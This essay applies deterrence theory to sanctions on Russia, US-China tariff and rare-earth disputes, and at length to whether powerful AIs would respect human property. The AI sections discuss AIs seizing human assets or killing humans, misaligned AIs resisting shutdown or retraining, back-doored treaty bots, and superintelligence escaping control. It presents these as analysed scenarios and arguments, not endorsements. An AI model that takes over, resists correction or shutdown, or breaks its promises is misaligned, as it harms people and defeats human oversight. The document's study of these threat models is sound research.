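In a memorandum signed in Budapest in 1994, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Russia broke that promise when it annexed Crimea in 2014, and the sanctions that followed were fairly limited. In late 2021 it massed troops along the border again. In December the G7 and the European Union warned that a further attack would have massive consequences and a severe cost. President Joe Biden later said that if Russia invaded, he would end Nord Stream 2, a new pipeline meant to carry Russian gas to Germany.

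Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and much of the threatened harm followed within days. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut several Russian banks off from the SWIFT messaging system and restricted technology exports. Many foreign companies also chose to leave Russia, but none of these harms led it to withdraw from Ukraine.

The Russian government may have failed to foresee its losses rather than accepted them in advance. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in March that nobody predicting the West's sanctions could have imagined that the reserves would be frozen. Lavrov had a motive to sound outraged, but leaving so much money within reach of Western governments suggests that Russia did not expect to lose it. If so, Russia did not consider the heaviest part of the cascade when it made its decision. Western governments had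 threatened great harm without saying exactly what they would do.

Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin said that the West would impose sanctions whatever Russia did. If he believed this, the threat of sanctions gave him less reason to hold back. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, wanted sanctions imposed in advance, while American officials argued that this would remove the deterrent. The American argument is consistent with deterrence theory, but the threat of sanctions did not prevent the invasion.

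Europe's dependence on Russian gas weakened the threat. The European Union bought around two-fifths of its imported gas from Russia, and Russia could doubt that it would give this up. This mutual dependence may have reassured the Russian government more than it restrained it. Russia probably also expected a quick victory, which would have left the West with less to gain by keeping up the pressure.

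Trade data suggest that Russia then found substitutes for much of the trade it lost. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, estimated the effect of the 2022–23 sanctions using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and distance apart. Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries fell by about 24 per cent relative to its trade with others, while its trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than ordinary rerouting would explain. The share of Russian crude oil exports going to China and India rose from 26 per cent in 2021 to about 75 per cent in early 2023, according to figures that Felbermayr and colleagues cite. Yalcin and colleagues say the new trade may have outweighed the lost trade, but they warn that their estimates are relative and that wartime data may be unreliable.

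The threat failed to prevent the invasion. It is unknown whether a more precise threat would have succeeded, or whether fear of further losses kept Russia from other steps, such as attacking the supply routes in Poland. The sanctions may also affect other governments. Felbermayr and colleagues report that nearly all scholars agreed sanctions would not get Russia out of Ukraine, but that most still wanted them to be severe because they might discourage other potential aggressors. Nobody has yet found a way to measure that effect.

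### Tariffs and rare earths

Russia's opponents together had a far larger economy than Russia. The United States and China are much closer to equal, and since 2025 each has tested what the other can bear.

In April 2025 President Donald Trump announced higher tariffs on almost all of America's trading partners, well above the rates the United States had agreed to in the WTO. Most partners looked for a compromise. Only China fought back with full force, according to The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip*. The two countries' tariffs on each other briefly passed 100 per cent. China also imposed export controls on seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and weapons. It had refined 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare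 earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

A truce in May lowered the tariffs, but each side soon accused the other of violating it. In October China greatly widened its controls, and Trump threatened a further tariff of 100 per cent. The two countries reached a new deal in Busan, South Korea, before that tariff took effect. The United States dropped it, halved another tariff to 10 per cent and rolled back new restrictions on Chinese companies, while China suspended the October controls for a year and agreed to buy more soybeans, according to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes*. The White House claimed that the deal also effectively removed the April controls, but Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) reported that China had left them in place to keep valuable leverage.

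China had already restricted other minerals in December 2024, so the United States had some warning of how China might respond to new tariffs. The United States still imposed tariffs in April 2025, but it gave up the next round after American manufacturers had felt the shortage of rare earths. This is better evidence that carrying out a threat can stop an escalation than that the threat deters the first breach. The effect of rare earths is also hard to separate from other pressures on Trump, including the turmoil in financial markets in April. China too had reason to settle, because it had its own exports to protect.

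The truce was still holding in late November 2026, but on short extensions, so neither government had to suspend its threats for long. It now runs to 10 January 2027. China has suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, although its general licensing rules and a ban on sales to American military users remain in force, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). On 25 November the United States proposed a new 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and warned that it could rise to 40 per cent if the talks collapse. An American official said the higher rate might apply if China failed to comply with the Busan deal, according to Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*.

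China's threat to withhold rare earths will probably weaken with time. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Nye and Robert Keohane distinguished a country's *sensitivity*, the harm it suffers before it can adjust, from its *vulnerability*, the harm that remains afterwards. The United States is very sensitive to a loss of rare earths, but may become less vulnerable. It has started a $10 billion stockpile and formed a group of 54 countries to develop other sources. The Standard's editorial *Washington's excess-capacity dragnet* estimates that new plants can't loosen China's hold on refining within three to five years. It adds that the search for alternatives speeds up each time China restricts supply. China therefore has a reason to hold the threat in reserve, but also a reason to use it before it weakens.

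Nye's idea of entanglement explains a different part of the restraint. Tariffs raise prices in the country that imposes them, even without retaliation. The cost of living was voters' main complaint when Trump's party lost heavily in the November 2026 midterm elections, and The Standard expects his government to be wary of raising it further.

The confrontation is weaker evidence about what weak parties can do. China could retaliate against the United States because it controlled something that American industry could not quickly replace. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union also faced tariffs in 2025. Together they might have been able to threaten a larger loss than China did, but each negotiated its own deal.

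## The dispute over powerful AI systems

Future AI systems that do every job better than people might also be able to overpower them, and people may have nothing to withhold from such systems as China can withhold rare earths. Some writers nevertheless expect powerful AIs to leave human lives and property alone, because the harm from seizing that property would spread back to the AIs. The agreement at stake is property law, which an AI strong enough to defy the courts would have to obey out of self-interest.

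### Why AIs might respect human property

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that people would be safer if the law let AIs earn wages and own property. An AI with investments would depend on its own property being secure, and on the property of everyone it deals with being secure too. If AIs seized everything humans own, Assadi expects that the AIs would also be harmed. Each would fear being next, and even one whose own property stayed safe would find less to buy, because others would work and invest less. He therefore expects AIs to choose not to rob humans, even if they easily could.

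The argument doesn't require AIs to like people or need their work, so it would hold even if humans only collected rents and dividends. The threatened loss comes from other AIs, much as Hobbes's Foole loses confederates he has never cheated. Assadi thinks this threat could restrain even an AI that wants only paperclips, a stock example in this debate, because it would have to weigh the risks of a revolt against the paperclips it could buy by working and investing.

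Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't expropriate Alaska, whose wealth he puts at about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. They could strip Alaskans of their rights by amending the constitution, and would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because total expropriation would damage trust in property. Daniel Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 interview for his podcast AXRP, objected that Alaskans would put up a fight. He also objected that other Americans are in much the same position as Alaskans, whereas AIs would not be in the same position as humans.

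Deterrence also depends on how much there is to seize. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion of goods and services a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent loss of $111 billion a year, less than 0.4 per cent of output, would outweigh the $1 trillion taken from Alaska. But humans would own nearly everything when AIs first acquired property. If AIs could seize assets worth $75 trillion in an economy of the same size, output would have to fall permanently by about 28 per cent before the seizure left them worse off, even if they bore the whole loss. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, and his comparison would fit that later period better.

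His historical evidence is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, took peasants' crops and banned private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. He acknowledges that the First World War and the civil war did some of this damage. The episode is good evidence that an economy collapses when nobody's property is safe, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a ruling group robs only outsiders, as American slaveholders did.

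### Three exceptions

Assadi accepts that AIs would have no reason to hold back if another rule served them better, and he considers three such rules. Under one, a single AI owns everything. If that AI could kill all humans and supply its own needs, it would have no other agents to alarm.

An AI might get that far ahead through a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AIs improve their own software at an accelerating pace. Whether this happens depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if the number is above one and fizzles out if it is below. Assadi thinks that in recent AI research the number is about as likely to be above one as not. But supplies of chips and data were growing throughout that period, and a sudden explosion would leave no time to make many more chips. He therefore puts the chance of a software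 intelligence explosion at 5 to 10 per cent.

AIs might also protect only those who can coordinate far better than humans. If AIs could all act as one, they would not need property rights, which exist to solve coordination problems. Assadi doubts that they could, because even fully rational parties hide information from each other and have trouble binding their future selves. AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of the builders could hide a back door in it. Assadi also denies that more skilled agents have to rob less skilled ones. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on the beach, but it doesn't take his stock. This is weak evidence that the rule against taking property enforces itself, though, because the seller can call the police.

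A rule that protects AIs and nobody else is the most worrying of the three because it doesn't require a single dominant AI or perfect coordination. Assadi doubts that AIs would see the line between themselves and humans as the natural one to draw, because most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war and future alliances may include both humans and AIs. He thinks that denying AIs rights would itself make that line stand out, as slavery did. In Haiti, for example, the ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804, after the slave revolt.

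### Eggs from a hen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reject the general argument, without naming Assadi, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that AIs could respect each other's claims without respecting humans' claims. People don't consider a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hen, and in the same way, they argue, one AI need not distrust another for robbing humans. They add that AIs would have a reason to prefer this arrangement, because they wouldn't have to treat slow, weak creatures as the owners of almost everything on Earth.

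Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They would expect the people living there to end up in control, though they couldn't predict when or how.

They add that AIs may establish trust in ways that humans can't. An AI might inspect another's mind to check whether it plans to steal. If their minds were too hard to read, AIs could redesign themselves to be more readable, or oversee the construction of a new AI that both sides trusted to represent them. Humans could not safely join such a deal, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

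The hen comparison raises the same question as Cole and Kehoe's theory of sovereign default, in which investors flee only if they take the default as a sign of general faithlessness. An AI that robs humans may show others only that it robs humans. Suppose an AI's property brings it 2 per round from the next round on, worth 18 today, and its share of the seized human property would be worth 4. It refuses to take part if this would raise its chance of losing everything next round by more than about 22 percentage points. If the other AIs' minds reassure it that the added danger is only 10 points, it expects to lose 1.8 and gain 4, so it joins in. (Inspection could also reveal that the others did mean to rob it next.)

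### Machines that expect to become obsolete

Filan put a version of this objection to Assadi, suggesting that AIs could take only from those who no longer produce anything. Assadi answered that this group would grow. In his example, the weakest AIs still do useful work after humans have stopped, but they will one day be replaced by better models too. They will then be idle owners in a world that has already accepted robbing idle owners, so they should oppose the first robbery.

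This is a better argument than the one from Alaska, because it explains why an AI might expect to be in the humans' position later. But it deters the AI only if the danger is fairly close. Suppose the AI would gain 4 from the seizure, earns 2 per round from its own property, and is certain to lose that property later as a result. It holds back only if the loss would begin within 15 rounds.

The argument also requires AI progress to continue after humans become obsolete. Filan pointed out that the best possible AI would have no successor to fear. Assadi replied that changes in fashion or business organisation could still make an optimal design less useful. He also asked why humans could not keep upgrading themselves if AIs could. Filan thought humans would probably be harder to upgrade, since engineers could design AIs for easy upgrading from the start.

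The most capable AIs might never fear becoming obsolete, and Filan imagined them doing 60 per cent of all work while weaker AIs did the rest. Assadi thought the strong AIs would still hesitate, because the weaker ones might respond to a seizure with something like a general strike. Filan suggested that the strong AIs could kill the weak ones and run copies of themselves on their computers. Assadi replied that this might not be worthwhile, because AIs facing expropriation could destroy the computers, and because an efficient economy may always need small, cheap models for repetitive work, so the strong AIs would have to build such models again.

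Filan then asked why humans eat pigs, if the strong spare the weak for fear of setting an example to someone stronger. Assadi said that animals don't observe a rule against killing either, and that most people have never considered how future AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. He conceded that the argument might be a reason for him to become a vegetarian again. Filan observed that even among people who work on AI risk, vegetarians seem to be a minority, which suggests that foreseeing a stronger successor has little effect by itself.

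Another weakness is that one AI's theft could set off others. Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of attempting expropriation, and that once one had done it, the rest had less reason to hold back. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one attempt is 39 per cent, and with 500 it is 92 per cent. Assadi found this concerning, but thought AIs might police each other to protect the system. But each AI might prefer to leave the policing to others.

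Assadi told Filan that he put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they didn't. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that one AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy. These are personal guesses, but they show how much his confidence depends on gradual progress.

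### Broken treaties with Native Americans

Both sides of this dispute draw on the United States' treatment of Native Americans. Assadi describes Thomas Jefferson's policy of encouraging tribes to take up intensive farming, so that they would need less land and the United States could take most of the rest. The Cherokee took up farming, but Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with them and expelled them to what is now Oklahoma. Other tribes then had good reason to distrust American offers, and Assadi thinks this distrust made later wars worse. He concludes that it was far from clear that taking everything served American interests.

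In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the powers that broke such treaties to players who believed they were in the last round of a game. The tribes could no longer retaliate, and the risk to their reputation did not stop the powers. They note that some European powers mostly kept their agreements, and that some of those tribes survive.

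Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger argument in this case. If Assadi is right about the later wars, the United States suffered linked penalties, but they didn't deter it. An AI might foresee such losses better than Jackson did, but an accurate forecast might not have changed the United States' decision, because it also kept the land.

Assadi rightly points out that conquerors have seldom taken everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. He told Filan that the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their land into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to collect taxes instead. In these cases the conquered were useful, either as taxpayers or as rulers whom others already obeyed. People who lived only on rents and dividends would not be useful to AIs in either way. Assadi's closest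 example of total expropriation is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where settlers had a vast technological advantage over the inhabitants and shared no legal system with them.

### Promises by an AI that is still growing

People might instead try to bargain with an AI while they can still shut it down, letting it grow in return for a share of what it later controls. Yudkowsky and Soares' supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns against this. Once the AI became a *superintelligence*, far more capable than any human, people could no longer punish it for breaking its word. They also doubt that training would give it anything like a human sense of honour. A weaker AI might promise sincerely, but Yudkowsky and Soares compare its mature form to an adult who feels no duty to keep promises made at age four.

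If people could predict what the AI would become, they could release only an AI that would keep its promise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people, who can't make that prediction, to someone buying a used car. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The purchase makes sense only if the car has at least an 80 per cent chance of working. A seller who sees that the buyer can't tell a working car from a broken one will offer a broken one, however much both would gain from an honest sale.

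Two AIs that could read each other might do better. Researchers at MIRI designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They showed that any two FairBots cooperate, even in a single encounter with no later punishment. In effect, FairBot penalizes defection in advance by withholding cooperation from any program that would defect. Humans can't prove that an AI will cooperate if they don't understand its reasoning. Assadi thinks AIs may have similar trouble, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves.

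### A stake in continued trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, also argues for AI rights, but on the basis of gains from trade with humans. It discusses AIs that are at least as capable as people and partly *misaligned*, meaning that the AIs pursue some goals humans don't want. Under present law, such an AI belongs to its maker. A company would rather have a system that shares 80 per cent of its goals than one that shares 40 per cent, so it has reason to switch off or retrain the second. The AI then has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act against it. This creates a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best to disable the other first, though both would be better off at peace.

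Threatening to punish an AI for doing harm does little if it already expects people to shut it down. As Salib and Goldstein (2024) explain in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, the AI loses nothing more if the threatened punishment is also shutdown. This is an extreme case of the problem of marginal deterrence. Salib and Goldstein don't think a legal right not to be switched off would solve it, because humans could not credibly promise to honour that right as AIs grew stronger, and because the right would help the AI only at humans' expense.

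They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it. But an AI could sell a cancer treatment in exchange for time on a company's computers, and a court could enforce that deal. Both sides gain from each such deal, and a war would end the trade. The AI then has something to lose, so the law can also deter it with fines and other ordinary penalties.

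This is the basic deterrence condition applied to trade. Trade worth 1 to the AI each round has a present value of 9 at a discount factor of 0.9. If the gains grow by 5 per cent per round, the value rises to about 16. If they shrink by 10 per cent per round because the AI needs people less and less, it falls to about 4.7. An AI that could gain 8 by attacking would attack only in the third case.

Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to last longer than many people think, because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose an AI can spend an hour either doing research worth 1,000 or cleaning ten server racks. Cleaning one rack means giving up research worth 100. A person who takes an hour to clean one rack is ten times slower, but the AI still gains by paying them anything less than 100 to do it. The trade stops if a robot can do the job for less than a person needs to live on. Salib and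 Goldstein accept that the incentives they describe fail once humans have no meaningful comparative advantage, whereas Assadi's argument is meant to work even then.

Their argument also excludes the strongest AIs. In an earlier AXRP interview, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib agreed with Filan that an AI faces no prisoner's dilemma if it has so little to fear from a war that it prefers one. Filan also asked whether reputation could support trade without legal rights. Salib thought it could on a small scale, mostly among parties who deal with each other often, but that complex economies also need law. At present, a company legally owns the money in its AI's digital wallet and could take it.

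### Strategies that others can read

Whether third parties protect the weak depends partly on what they can observe. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Michael Glass (2026) studied encounters in which one player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally or keeps them all, and the other player can do nothing about it. Each player publishes a short text describing how it decides, and the dictator's decision can depend on the other player's text. A language model reads both texts and works out what the dictator would do.

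Glass entered nine strategies, and each played every strategy as both dictator and recipient. The one that always took finished last, and the one that always shared finished eighth. The best performer, Mirror, shared only with those who would share with it. Conditional sharing did well partly because each extra unit matters less to a player who already has a lot. A dictator lost so little by sharing, and a recipient gained so much, that one share received made up for about five given.

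Of the two strategies behind Mirror, Chivalry protected unconditional sharers and Cooperation coalition took from them. Chivalry treated each player as that player would treat someone who always shares, so it punished players who took from unconditional sharers. With one such protector present, taking from unconditional sharers was worthwhile only if there were more than five of them. Cooperation coalition's reason for taking from them was that their generosity sustained exploiters. The two strategies therefore punished each other, even though both rewarded ordinary cooperation.

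Glass then modelled a population in which strategies spread if they earn more. In about 80 per cent of 2,000 random starting mixtures, Cooperation coalition survived and unconditional sharers almost disappeared. In the other 20 per cent, Chivalry prevailed and unconditional sharers remained at about 17 per cent of the population. Chivalry needed a substantial head start over Cooperation coalition to win. The outcome that protected unconditional sharers was no longer stable when about 11 per cent of the players cared only about total welfare.

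Observers who can read a strong party's strategy may deter it from robbing someone who can't retaliate, but they may also join in the robbery. This complicates the supplement's point about mind-reading. AIs that could inspect each other might protect humans if enough of them refused to deal with any AI that would rob us. Humans could not ensure this protection by being harmless and generous.

The game can't predict how actual AIs would behave. Unconditional sharers "disappear" because players stop choosing their strategy, not because anyone kills them. Glass notes that the game has only single encounters, all-or-nothing decisions and texts that are assumed to be honest. Cooperation also requires players to value extra units less as they get more, which an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might not do. Most importantly, every strategy is the recipient half the time. A player that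 was always the dictator would gain by taking every time, because nobody could ever withhold anything from it.

### Agreements between states to limit AI

States that agree to limit AI face a similar problem, because the first to build a superintelligence might become too powerful to punish. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a deterrent that would act before then, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly and if necessary by attacking its data centres. Suppose the state would gain 100 from success and lose 20 from a failed attempt. It would expect to gain by trying unless its rivals had at least an 83 per cent chance of stopping it in time, so they would need to find the project early and agree that it had gone too far.

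In November 2025, MIRI researchers proposed a formal agreement among a coalition of states led by the United States and China. It would cap the computing power used to train AIs, track the chips, check how states use them and ban some research. Aaron Scher and his co-authors concede that governments don't yet have the political will for this, and that new methods of building AI could weaken the limits. Deterrence would be easier if governments shared the researchers' fear that a superintelligence would escape its makers' control. If the state in the example thought success had a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, with a loss of 200 instead of a gain of 100, success would be worth only 10 on average, and a 33 per cent chance of being stopped would be enough to deter it. A government that dismissed the danger would still value success at 100.
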